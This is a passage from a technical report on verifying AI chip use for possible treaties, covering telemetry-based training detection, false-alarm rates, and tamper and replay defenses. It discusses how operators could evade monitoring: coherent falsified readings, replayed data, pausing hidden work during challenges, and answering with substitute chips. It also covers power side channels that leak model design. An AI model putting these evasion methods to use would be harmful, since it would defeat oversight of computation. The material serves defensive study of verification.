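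Cooling is the most likely source of honest error. If the air actually enters at 35 °C, the estimate drops from 600 to 500 watts. If the fans have slowed and the heat sink removes only 10 watts per degree, the estimate matches the reported 300 watts. The operator runs the fans, so the verifier would need its own measurements of airflow and air temperature before it could accuse the operator of false reporting.

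The delay is harder to explain away. In this example, a chip limited to 700 watts can't warm by more than 2.3 °C per second, even with no cooling at all. A sudden jump in temperature, perhaps where one recording ends and another begins, would look suspicious whatever the fans were doing. Real chips respond less simply, because the silicon warms and cools faster than the heat sink, so a verifier would have to measure each chip model's response. *Kareus* (2026), a study of energy use in training, found that a five-second pause reliably brought its GPUs below 32 °C. It also notes that temperature affects power in turn.

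### How closely honest readings agree

A verifier can call two readings inconsistent only if they differ by more than honest readings do. Yang and colleagues found that the power reported by one RTX 3090 had an almost perfectly linear relationship to an external meter's readings. A verifier could therefore remove most of the sensor's 5 percent error by calibrating each card once against a good meter.

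Calibration doesn't correct for what the sensor misses between samples. Yang and colleagues ran a load on an A100 that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the same interval at which the sensor updates. Because the sensor covers only 25 of those milliseconds, the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. Adding short delays, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle, reduced the standard deviation to below 5 percent. A chip's unaltered readings can therefore differ greatly from an accurate meter's when the workload repeats quickly and regularly.

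Rahman and Tajdari compared GPU readings with a meter outside the computer. They plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 into a consumer smart plug and recorded both power values once a second during 49 workloads. For the 13 undisguised workloads, including an idle one, the best fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts,

with a typical error of 38 watts. The 76 watts is mostly the rest of the computer. The 0.97 is slightly odd, because a power supply wastes some electricity and each extra watt at the card should therefore take more than a watt from the wall. Small timing mismatches tend to flatten a fitted line, which may be the reason.

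The line explained 80 percent of the variation in wall power. When Enskat and Wiesner made a similar comparison on two other GPU models under stable load, it explained more than 99 percent. The 38-watt error therefore probably comes more from changing loads and the rest of the computer than from the GPU's sensor.

In the 36 disguised workloads, the smart plug also captured power use outside the GPU, which the GPU's counters missed. Four of the disguises kept the CPU so busy that this power was 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for undisguised machine learning and scientific work. However, undisguised jobs that prepare a lot of data also load the CPU, so high power outside the GPU is only a reason to look more closely.

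This sort of comparison would easily expose a crude lie. If the card drew 350 watts and the telemetry showed 100, the 250-watt gap would be more than six times the typical error. But training and inference can draw about the same average power, so an operator who wants training to pass for inference may only need to falsify how the power varies over time. To catch that, the verifier needs a meter fast enough to record the rises and falls in power, so they can be compared with the telemetry.

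A single meter covering many chips also leaves more room for false readings. Ten thousand H100s at full power draw 7 megawatts. A 1 percent error in comparing the meter with the sum of the chips' readings is 70 kilowatts, as much as 100 of those chips draw at full power.

### Why coherence can't settle the matter

Power grids give the clearest theory of how false readings can agree with one another. A control center uses many meter readings to estimate a smaller number of underlying quantities, such as voltage angles. It then uses those estimates to calculate what each meter should have read. The differences between actual and calculated readings are called residuals, and large residuals suggest a faulty meter.

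Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test has a blind spot. In their simplified model, the readings are

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of underlying quantities, *e* is the measurement error and *H* is a table of how each reading depends on each quantity. Suppose someone adds a false amount *a* to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some change *c* in the underlying quantities, the estimate shifts by *c* and the residuals don't change at all. The false readings describe a different state of the grid, but a physically possible one.

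If *m* meters are used to estimate *n* unknown quantities, someone who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 of them can always falsify the readings coherently, and far fewer are often enough. In a simulated power grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 well-chosen ones was enough in most cases to introduce a specific error into one estimate.

The same reasoning shows why a verifier benefits from its own meter. Suppose three readings depend on one unknown, the chip's true power: the on-chip power value, the temperature under known cooling, and the verifier's meter. Then *m* − *n* + 1 = 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. An operator who controls all three readings can report any power. If the operator controls only the first two, any lie bigger than the measurement error will conflict with the meter. Adding more counters that the operator also controls adds little evidence, even if all the readings agree.

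Liu and colleagues stress that an attacker has to know how the grid is configured, which power companies usually keep secret. A data center operator, by contrast, knows its own hardware and can record as much genuine telemetry as it wants.

### Random challenges

Industrial control engineers took up the replay problem after Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, explain that replayed readings from a steadily running machine have the statistics that ordinary detectors expect, so the detectors accept them. Mo and Sinopoli had proposed a remedy, now called physical watermarking, in 2009. The controller adds small, secret, random changes to its commands, and a recording can be detected because it doesn't respond to them as real readings would. These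 changes make the machine run slightly less well, so Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, look for the best balance between performance and detection.

A verifier could try something similar on an AI chip. For example, it could divide 200 seconds into 20 slots and randomly choose whether the chip runs a known load or pauses in each one. An old recording would have about a one in a million chance of matching all 20. Smaller changes in load would interrupt less paid work but be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

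Watermarking works in industrial control because the attacker doesn't know the random commands. A data center operator can see the verifier's commands, because it runs the host computer that passes them to the chip. It could in principle work out the expected response and synthesize readings to match. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues recommend active tests in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* because passive detection can fail against attackers who know how the system behaves. When a chip's readings pass through the operator's software, however, an active test rules out a simple replay of old readings but not readings synthesized live.

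### Protecting the readings

Each available defense covers only part of the problem, so a verifier would have to combine several.

| Defense | What it can catch | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the chip's own readings | A change to one reading | That the operator hasn't falsified them all, and its data on cooling |
| Protected path from sensor to report | Changes by software on the host computer | The chip maker and the sensor circuit |
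| Signature that includes a fresh random number | Changes in transit, and replay | The secret key, and the data that the chip signs |
| Verified monitoring software | A modified monitor or detector | The firmware and driver that supply its data |
| Independent meter | A false power reading that differs enough from the meter's | The meter, and that no supply bypasses it |
| Timed computing challenge | A chip with less free capacity than reported | The expected response time, and that no other chip responds |

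Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the protected path, the signature and the verified software. A secure area in the GPU's firmware could provide the protected path by reading the sensors directly, so the host computer would have no chance to change the values.

For the signature, the verifier would send a new random number, called a nonce, with each request. The chip would combine the nonce with its readings and sign the result with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the readings came from that chip and hadn't changed since it signed them. An old recording would contain the wrong nonce, so the verifier could detect it.

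The monitoring software needs its own check because an operator could replace it with a version that labels everything as inference. Under secure boot, each piece of software runs only after the previous one has checked its signature. Rahman and Tajdari want these signature checks to cover the monitoring program, the detector's parameters and the code that calculates the detector's features.

Even with all three protections, a signature shows only where a reading came from. If somebody tampers with the shunt resistor on the circuit board, the chip will sign a false power value. The temperature might reveal the tampering, because the chip would be hotter than expected at its reported power. An independent meter would be a more direct check.

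No accelerator on sale appears to sign its power or utilization readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, published in February 2026 by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, describes even the H100 as having no tamper-proof usage log, and warns that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The H100 has a confidential-computing mode that protects customers' data from the host, but Monfared and colleagues credit it only with "basic telemetry sealing", not with a guaranteed account of how the chip is used. They add that researchers have broken such protections cheaply, and that NVIDIA doesn't claim to resist advanced physical attacks. Physical attacks would matter a great deal in a treaty between states, because the operator would have the chips in its own building for years.

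### Timed computing challenges

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that a verifier could use without trusting the host computer or the GPU. The verifier sends the chip a problem based on fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A chip that is busy with something else should respond more slowly. They tested four kinds of problem on an H100 and a T4, an older and much smaller data-center GPU.

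| Challenge | What the chip has to do | What slows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one gives a result below a target | Competition for memory and general-purpose cores |
| Repeated squaring | Square a large number many times, each step using the last result | Competition for general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply very large matrices until a result meets a target | Competition for matrix-multiplication units |
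| Memory test | Calculate a value from random data stored in the GPU's memory | Having moved the data elsewhere |

Like Bitcoin mining, the hash puzzle takes many attempts to solve, but the verifier can check an answer with one calculation. The number of attempts depends on luck, so the standard deviation of the solving time is as large as the average. The average time over 100 puzzles is uncertain by about 10 percent, and reducing that to 5 percent takes 400 puzzles. On the T4, puzzles took longer to solve while a language model was running, and a 9-gigabyte model delayed them more than a 2-gigabyte one.

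Repeated squaring gives much steadier times because it involves no luck. Each step depends on the previous result, so a chip can't speed up one chain by splitting it among its cores. The tests therefore ran up to 256 chains in parallel. As before, running language models slowed the answers.

The matrix puzzle uses the part of the chip that does most of the computation in AI. On the H100, each attempt multiplied two square matrices with 32,768 rows. The verifier can check the result without repeating the multiplication. If the chip returns *C* as the product *A* × *B*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) equals *C* × *r*. A wrong answer passes each check at most half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Five checks need about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication.

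The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data that can't be compressed. At unpredictable moments within two-minute intervals, they requested a calculation that reads the data in an unpredictable order. An H100 can read its own memory about 50 times as fast as it can fetch data over the PCIe link, so moving the data to the host computer delays the answer. In 550 tests, the difference in response time was more than 350 milliseconds. The delay was also visible when a 72-billion-parameter model took up so much memory that some of the data had to move.

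Monfared and colleagues also measured the tests' effects over ten minutes with a language model running. The three computing puzzles increased power use, took up memory and noticeably slowed the model. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it kept its 60 gigabytes occupied throughout. That would make the chip useless for most large models, so the test is better suited to chips the operator has declared idle than to chips serving customers.

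All four challenges measure spare capacity, so they could show that a chip reported as idle is busy. They couldn't distinguish training from declared inference, because either would slow the answers. Monfared and colleagues ran only inference alongside the challenges. An operator might also pause hidden work whenever a challenge arrived. The study gives no alarm thresholds, false-positive rates or detection rates, and Monfared and colleagues don't present the tests as proof of what a chip is doing.

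A different chip might also answer in place of the one under test. Monfared and colleagues suggest identifying the GPU model by its tiny rounding errors, which differ between models but not between two H100s. That is enough for their aim of ruling out other kinds of hardware. It is a bigger problem for a verifier looking for hidden training, because an undeclared H100 could answer while the declared one trains. Challenging every declared chip at the same moment would help, since the operator would then need a spare chip for each declared chip it wanted to keep training.

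## What does a mismatch prove, and how often would honest operators cause one?

An alarm shows that readings differ from what the verifier expected, but not why. Kimpson's signature check was in alarm for 99.8 percent of the undeclared non-AI work, so its alarm indicates undeclared work but doesn't identify that work as training. A higher score doesn't make training more likely either, because non-AI work scored as high as training did.

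Even a detector that recognizes training can't prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson also ran jobs that went through every step of training but discarded each update, and the check flagged every window. An operator might run such a job to test new hardware.

### Seven explanations for an alarm

| Explanation | Observations that favor it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | A regular dip at each update, at the same moment on many chips | Dip tested on single chips; synchronized dips mostly simulated |
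| Other undeclared work | The signature check raises an alarm but a training classifier doesn't | Tested on one chip |
| Mistake in the declaration | Every chip that runs one kind of job raises alarms, and only during that job | Tested on one chip for omitted idling and prefill; the rest is inference |
| Failing sensor | Readings freeze or stop, or the problem follows the sensor to another chip | Production records show gaps; the rest is inference |
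| Failing chip or cooling | Temperature creeps up over hours, clocks drop, the driver logs errors | Production records, with nobody trying to imitate a fault |
| Changed firmware or settings | Alarms begin on many chips right after an update | Inference, though a driver update is known to have changed one card's power readings |
| Altered readings | The chip's counters disagree with the verifier's own meter | Inference |

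A mismatch can have more than one cause at once. An operator might train secretly on a chip whose fan is failing, so finding a fault doesn't rule out a breach.

### Honest loads with a training-like rhythm

A facility meter detects training by its periodic power draw, but other loads can be periodic too. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second that came from the card's own power controller. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. Those frequencies are within the range their tracker searches, so an honest operator's chip could produce a spectral line that looks like training.

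The problem should shrink as the number of chips grows, because the controllers aren't synchronized and their fluctuations mostly cancel. Synchronized training would stand out from those fluctuations about 100 times more on 10,000 chips than on one, but only about 8 times more on a rack of 72.

Inference can also be regular. Some operators dedicate servers to prefill, and under sustained demand these may process batches at a steady pace. Offline batch inference, such as running a large set of test questions through a model, repeats the same forward passes and data transfers. Kimpson and colleagues expect both could resemble training, but they didn't measure either.

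They did simulate five loads that train no model:

- training with every update discarded
- gradient calculations without an update
- a non-AI program running in a loop
- an oscillating power controller
- inference requests that arrive in regular pulses

Three classifiers had perfectly separated training from ordinary inference. With thresholds set for a 1 percent false-positive rate, every classifier labeled at least 97 percent of the traces from each of these loads as training.

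The experiment shows which loads would cause false alarms, but not how common those loads are. The simulator generated the first three loads from its model of training, with little or no change, so they were almost certain to be mistaken for training. The pulsed requests raised and lowered the load by 50 percent at exact intervals, which seems unlikely for a service with many independent users. Still, a false-positive rate measured on irregular inference may be far below the rate at a facility whose inference is regular.

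Gravitational-wave observatories have a similar problem, and they discard signals that match a catalog of frequencies known to come from their own instruments. A verifier could keep such a catalog for each facility. But the verifier would need access to the hardware to compile it, and an operator who knew the catalog could shift its training rhythm to a listed frequency.

### How often hardware fails

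*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of language-model training on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 10,000 would have about five failures a day.

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) analyzes maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Software caused 46 percent of the recorded faults, hardware 41 percent, and the building or its environment 13 percent. Readings such as GPU and memory temperatures often behaved differently in the eight hours before a fault. Memory faults were harder to predict from these readings, and the best evidence for them was the occasional error code.

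Other faults give little or no warning. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) distinguishes gradual overheating from cases where a GPU abruptly disappears from the monitoring system. These disappearances are hard for a verifier to interpret because an operator who disconnects the monitor leaves the same gap in the data. NVIDIA's driver logs a numbered error code for many faults, which would help to distinguish a fault from a deliberate disconnection. But the driver runs on the operator's computer, so the operator could forge the log.

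### Telling a fault from interference

*Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) argues that detecting an anomaly and finding its cause should be separate steps. Its system, Unveil, looks for faults that slow AI jobs without stopping them. Unveil takes about 400 readings from a server every 100 milliseconds, and three statistical detectors compare each three-second window with earlier windows from the same job. If at least two detectors flag a window, Unveil ranks the readings by how unusual they are and keeps the three most unusual kinds as a fingerprint. It then searches a library for a known fault that shares at least two of the three.

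The most obvious symptom can point to the wrong cause. In one test, the team ran a communication program on the processor farther from the server's network card. Unusual GPU readings were overrepresented in the fingerprints, even though the GPUs were fine.

Chen and colleagues built the library on one cluster and tested it on another with a newer GPU model. In runs with a deliberate fault, 40 percent of the flagged windows matched the correct fingerprint. In healthy runs, none of the flagged windows matched any fault. When a single detector was enough to flag a window, only 6.1 percent of flagged windows in faulty runs matched correctly, and 3.3 percent of those in healthy runs matched a fault that wasn't there. The team also describes a memory-management problem that wrongly matched the fingerprint of a GPU with too little power.

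These tests involved faults rather than cheating, which limits what a verifier can conclude from them. Unveil compares each job with its own past, so it can miss a problem that is present from the start and never changes. It might miss hidden training that began before monitoring for the same reason. An operator could also create a real fault as cover for cheating.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of deliberate interference: redirecting a program to the attacker's code, skipping layers of a neural network, corrupting memory by reading it very rapidly, and slowing memory down. It compared detailed counter readings from each kernel with recordings of the same kernel running normally, and raised an alarm only after four mismatches in a row.

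Average detection rates were 95 to 100 percent, with false-positive rates of 2 to 9 percent. A sorting program had the worst result, with 87 percent detection and 25 percent false positives. Some of its kernels finished so fast that the counters gave fewer than 20 readings for each. Honest recordings also matched less well when another program ran on the same GPU. Similarity to a clean recording fell from 0.98 to 0.95 with extra copies of the same neural network, and to 0.90 with an unrelated program.

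When an attack skipped a layer, one kernel was missing from the sequence. This suggests a rule of thumb that a fault tends to make the same sequence of operations run slower or hotter, while different work changes the operations themselves. The rule isn't reliable, because the memory-slowing attack mimics a fault. It also needs readings that show individual operations, and Almusaddar and colleagues assume the attacker can't alter the counters that provide them.

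Ordinary GPU readings are much less informative. *eACGM* (2025) used utilization, memory, temperature and other readings to find cases where several programs were competing for one GPU, and was right only 65 percent of the time. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes an imitation cryptocurrency miner that drew 87 watts on an L40S GPU, twice the idle level, while utilization read zero. The paper treats this combination as a sign of malicious work, but a broken utilization counter could also produce it, as could a chip waiting for work with its clocks still at full speed.

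### False flags across 10,000 chips

A false-positive rate that sounds low for one chip produces many false flags across a data center. Suppose a verifier uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to monitor 10,000 chips, with a verdict on each chip every 30 seconds. That makes 28.8 million verdicts a day. If all the work is honest, a 3.06 percent false-positive rate produces about 881,000 false flags a day.

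Suppose that 1 percent of the windows are training. The classifier catches 98.9 percent of these, which gives about 285,000 correct flags and 872,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in four is correct. If only 0.1 percent of the windows are training, one flag in 32 is correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, where most runs were training, 97.4 percent of flags were correct.

If inspectors could look into ten false flags a day, the false-positive rate per window would have to be about 1 in 3 million. No experiment so far has been large enough to measure a rate that low. Rahman and Tajdari's main test used 26,496 windows in total.

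The signature check hasn't been tested for long enough either. It raised one alarm during idling, a rate that would produce about 29,000 alarms a day from 10,000 idle chips. For decode, the upper limit from Kimpson's short test would allow as many as 1.5 million a day.

### Why false flags come in clusters

The obvious remedy is to ignore isolated flags, as Kimpson's monitor does with its three-of-five rule. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent.

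If they are, the rule works extremely well. The chance that at least three of five honest windows are flagged is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

where *p* is the false-positive rate for one window. With *p* = 0.0306, this is about 1 in 3,700.

At the other extreme, an error might last for a whole job. About 3 percent of honest jobs would then be flagged in every window, and the rule would remove none of those flags. The table compares the two cases for 10,000 chips, with 1 percent of the work being training and one verdict for each separate block of five windows.

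| Rule and type of error | False flags or alarms a day | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged window counts | 872,000 | 25% |
| Three of five, independent errors | 1,600 | 97% |
| Three of five, errors that last a whole job | 174,000 | 25% |

The last total is lower than the first only because there are fewer verdicts. If each chip runs one job all day, those 174,000 alarms come from the same 300 or so chips.

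Real errors are somewhere in between. Consecutive windows from one job come from the same program on the same chip at a similar temperature, so their features are similar and the classifier tends to repeat its mistakes. Rahman and Tajdari had only 537 runs of permitted work, so if each error lasted a whole run, about 16 misclassified runs could account for the entire 3.06 percent error rate. The true rate for another mix of honest jobs could easily be several times higher or lower.

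Kimpson's recordings contain both brief and persistent errors. Requiring flags in three of five consecutive windows would remove the isolated flags at the start of decode runs. But the flags on idling varied greatly from day to day, so some errors depend on the session. The hardened classifier flagged all honest prefill, which no rule about consecutive windows could correct.

Overlapping windows weaken the rule further. Kimpson's five-second windows start one second apart, so each second of the recording is in five consecutive windows, and one brief disturbance could affect all five verdicts. That may be why the choice of rule made little difference. With rules from two of three windows to five of five, the monitor detected every hidden episode and raised at most two alarms on decode and four on idling.

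The number of alarms also depends on how a monitor counts them. Kimpson's alarm ends only after five unflagged windows in a row, so a long violation counts as one alarm. During 57 minutes of non-AI work, the monitor registered four alarms, although it was in alarm almost the whole time. A verifier needs to know both the number of alarms and how long they lasted.

The day-long test for the facility meter also depends on errors being independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a background load lasting weeks could make a real facility's false alarms more correlated than the simulated ones.

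### What nuclear inspectors call an anomaly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) separates a suspicious observation from a conclusion about what a country has done.

A discrepancy is an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between those records and the country's reports or inspectors' observations. If the agency can't find a satisfactory explanation, it may determine that declared material is missing. An anomaly is "an unusual observable condition which might result from diversion of nuclear material", from misuse of items under safeguards, or from another problem that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion. Neither is a finding of breach, and according to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, both normally have innocent causes.

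Kimpson suggests treating an alarm from a chip the same way, as a reason to investigate. Several of the IAEA's examples of possible anomalies have close equivalents in a data center, such as refusing access, tampering with the agency's equipment, or making significant unreported changes to a facility. The list also includes failing to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". Under a similar rule for AI chips, a sensor that kept breaking would count as an anomaly even if nobody was at fault, so an operator couldn't benefit from unreliable equipment.

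The comparison with uranium is limited because a chip may show no trace of a computation an hour after it ends, while uranium missing from a store will still be missing when inspectors arrive. Under the additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for places on a site they are already visiting. An operator could stop a training job and clear the chip's memory in far less time.

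### From an alarm to an inspection

Follow-up for AI chips should therefore begin with checks that are cheap and that the operator won't notice. One possible order, which no one has tried in practice, is:

1. **Recheck the instrument.** The verifier looks for gaps, frozen values and loose probes, and saves the raw readings.
2. **Compare other evidence.** It checks the chip's counters, neighboring chips and the facility meter for the same period. If a whole row of chips became hotter at once, cooling is a likely cause.
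3. **Ask the operator.** The operator provides job schedules, maintenance records and any firmware changes, and can correct a mistaken declaration.
4. **Repeat the declared job.** The operator runs it again while the verifier watches. If the alarm returns, the reference recordings may be incomplete or out of date. A known training job can confirm that the monitor still works.
5. **Swap the parts.** The verifier moves the probe to another chip, and the operator moves the job. A sensor fault should follow the probe, a hardware fault should stay with the chip, and an unusual workload should follow the job.
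6. **Inspect the chip.** Inspectors examine the board, the firmware and whatever is in memory.

The verifier could automate the first two steps, and would have to if it received thousands of alarms a day. The third step warns the operator, so a verifier with strong evidence of training might skip from the second step to the sixth. Speed would matter less if chips saved occasional snapshots of their memory, as Shavit proposes, because inspectors could examine what the memory held before the warning.

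What inspectors must prove depends on the rule. If operators must declare every job, proof of undeclared work is enough to show a violation. If an agreement bans only large training runs, inspectors must also show that the work was training and that it was large enough to break the limit, and a mismatch alone can't establish either.

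## What would a verifier have to install, and what secrets could it expose?

Inspectors can follow up on an alarm only if instruments were installed beforehand. A verifier could put software on every server, a probe on every card, or meters on racks and halls. The table compares these options for a facility with 10,000 chips, assuming eight chips per server for the software and 72 per rack for the meters.

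| | Software reading on-chip counters | Probe on each card | Meters on racks or halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to run a program on every server | Physical access to every card's power cable | Access to the power supply, sometimes inside the rack |
| Number needed | 1,250 copies of the program | 10,000 probes | About 140 for racks, or a few for whole halls |
| Data per day | About 30 gigabytes | About 70 terabytes at the slowest rate tested | 1 gigabyte or less |
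| Tamper protection | Signed readings, a protected path and verified software | Seals on the probes and a trusted route for their output | Seals, and checks that no supply bypasses the meters |
| Upkeep | New tests after driver updates | Refitting whenever someone replaces a card | Calibration and an up-to-date wiring plan |

Software is by far the easiest to install, but it relies on protections inside the chip that no accelerator on sale appears to have. Probes avoid that problem but need much more labor. If the card were replaced after each of the five or so failures expected daily among 10,000 GPUs, someone the verifier trusts would have to refit and reseal about five probes every day. Gargiulo and Kulp say that probes would also need regulation of their own. A verifier also can't clamp probes onto the modules in most large training servers.

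A verifier would need far fewer meters, at one per rack, than probes, at one per chip, so the meters could be inspected regularly. The difference in number grows with scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Covering them all would take 20.2 million probes, or about 280,000 meters if every chip were in a 72-chip rack.

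Published costs are scarce. The parts for a PowerSensor3 meter cost under €100, so the parts for 10,000 meters would cost less than €1 million. That total excludes the seals, the inspectors and the work of opening the servers, which together could easily cost more than the parts.

Most proposed agreements would combine instruments with people. Five of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tamper-proof cameras, which could guard the probes and meters as well as the chips. If monitoring can't provide enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator switch the chips off while the verifier continuously confirms that they stay off. Power readings suit that task well because a rack without power can't train anything. Even a slow meter would be enough, provided it covers every supply.

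### What data centers already collect

Operators already record many of the readings a verifier would want. They monitor power to stay within their energy budgets and temperature to catch cooling problems before chips slow down or age prematurely.

NVIDIA now offers a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server, and the agent sends readings to a service in NVIDIA's cloud. The operator can view its whole fleet in one place, and NVIDIA writes that the service immediately shows anomalies such as power or temperature crossing a threshold. According to Converge Digest, a technology news site, the service is free for customers with NVIDIA's recent data-center systems (Hopper, Blackwell or Vera Rubin).

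Some telemetry therefore already reaches an outside party, but that party is the chip maker. NVIDIA presents the service as a way to increase GPU uptime and describes it as opt-in and customer-installed, so an operator with something to hide could choose not to install it. The agent's code is open source, so customers can check what it collects, and a regulator could adapt it.

According to NVIDIA, the agent also gathers evidence of the GPU's integrity and signs it with certificates stored on the device. That would help a verifier confirm that the chip is genuine. But the signature doesn't appear to cover the power and utilization readings, which still pass through the operator's computer.

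Other records mostly stay with the operator or, in the case of billing data, with its electricity company.

### Chips from other makers

The experiments on detecting training used only NVIDIA hardware. The only evidence from other chips comes from Enskat and Wiesner, who measured power on one model of AMD chip, and Chowdhury and colleagues, who identified five classes of activity on a reconfigurable chip. There seem to be no published tests of training detectors on the AI chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei design.

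A facility meter should work best across different chips, because synchronized training makes power draw rise and fall in a regular pattern on any kind of chip. A probe would need new recordings for each chip design. Counters may work worst across different chips, because each chipmaker chooses what to report and how to define it.

Signed readings require the verifier to trust the chip maker, which may also be the operator under inspection. Google and Amazon, for example, run many of the chips they design in their own data centers. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors might not trust Huawei's signatures, and Chinese inspectors might not trust NVIDIA's. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that instruments outside the chip could cover hardware without built-in security, but they leave open whether this would work in every case.

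### What the readings give away

The nine NVML counters don't contain a model's parameters or data, but the model's design affects how much power it uses and when, so the readings can indirectly reveal some of that design. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel.

Gargiulo and Kulp cite *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* by Maia and colleagues (2022), which used magnetic signals from a GPU to infer the arrangement and size of a network's layers. They also cite studies that used physical signals to reconstruct users' text from mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks depends on the text. Kulp, who also argues for the probe, co-wrote one of the studies on reconstructing text.

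An attacker may not need a special sensor. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used only the power and temperature values that NVIDIA's software reports, read seven times a second. In its scenario, two cloud customers share one GPU. An NVIDIA GPU can be divided into slices, each with its own memory and computing units, but all the slices share power and temperature sensors. A customer on one slice can therefore, without administrator rights, read values that depend on a neighbor's work.

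Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded two-minute traces on an A40, a data-center GPU, while it ran language and image models. Larger models drew more power and warmed the chip faster. A neural network trained on these traces identified the correct model family 95 percent of the time for language models and 91 percent for image models. It also identified details such as the number of layers with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers also used what they had learned to build substitutes for image models, and inputs designed to fool the substitutes fooled the originals in 93 percent of cases.

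These results don't show that power draw would reveal the design of an unknown frontier model. Chaudhuri and colleagues made 100 recordings of each model and split them between training and testing, so the network had usually trained on other recordings of the models it was tested on. The largest language models they list had about 3 billion parameters. They also let the GPU cool to a standard temperature before each recording.

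A verifier could learn more than a neighboring customer. It would have months of readings and, for a signature check, labeled recordings of the operator's models. Even a facility meter could reveal something about a permitted training run. In the earlier example of 16,000 H100s with six-second steps, a rival who knew the number of chips and their speed could work out the FLOP per step from the rhythm of the readings. Dividing by 6 gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁸. If the rival also knew that each step used 16 million tokens, it could calculate that the model had about 400 billion parameters.

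When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leak, NVIDIA replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, including confidential computing and shared GPUs. It also said it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. The advice to disable telemetry conflicts with verification by on-chip counters, because the operators with the most valuable secrets would switch off the readings a verifier needs.

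### Keeping the secrets in

A verifier could protect secrets by collecting fewer readings, processing them inside a sealed device, or releasing only the verdict. Researchers have tested parts of this approach for detection, but no experiment seems to have measured how much secrecy each safeguard adds.

| Safeguard | Does detection still work? | Does it protect the model's design? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower sampling | Yes, in tests with all three kinds of instrument | Not tested; seven readings a second were enough for *Energon* |
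| Processing in a sealed device | Should be unaffected, but no device has been tested | Not tested |
| Releasing only a verdict | Yes, because detectors already produce verdicts | Not tested |

**Slower sampling** could expose fewer secrets. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needed one reading of each counter per second, the simulated facility meter needed only two readings per second, and the probe still worked at about 38,000. These rates should hide much of the fine detail of individual operations. They may not hide a model's size, because larger models in *Energon* differed from smaller ones in overall power and in how quickly the chip warmed, and both differences would still be visible with slow sampling. Chaudhuri and colleagues wanted to sample once a second but could not get below seven times a second, so nobody knows how well their method would work at the slower rate.

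A detector can ignore absolute power levels, as the probe's detector does, but this protects the operator's secrets only if the verifier never receives the raw readings.

A sealed device would hold the detector, take readings from the probe or meter, and delete them after use. It could be small, since the detector only has to calculate about 30 features and run them through some decision trees. Processing the readings locally would also save the verifier from moving 70 terabytes a day. Trust is the harder problem, because the operator has to believe that the device isn't secretly storing or transmitting the readings, and the verifier has to believe that the operator hasn't altered it. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with information barriers, the equipment they use to measure secret warheads.

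A device that releases only a yes-or-no verdict every five seconds would output 17,280 bits a day, or about 2 kilobytes, per chip, compared with about 7 gigabytes of probe readings. Even so, a verifier that could load any reference might try one model design after another until the device reported a match. The operator would therefore want to approve each reference and limit how many the verifier can use.

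Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to resolve. A verifier that receives only a "mismatch" result can't look for a frozen sensor or compare neighboring chips. As a compromise, the device could store encrypted readings for a few weeks, which could be decrypted only if both sides agreed. An operator with something to hide would probably refuse to decrypt them, so the rules would have to define what a refusal means.

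### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no US law or international agreement in force appears to require AI chips to report their workloads, or operators to report tampering with such readings. The treaties that would do so are still proposals.

Existing rules focus on AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. None of these duties involves chip readings. A June 2026 presidential order lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can decline, as Newsday (2026) reported. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September is also voluntary.

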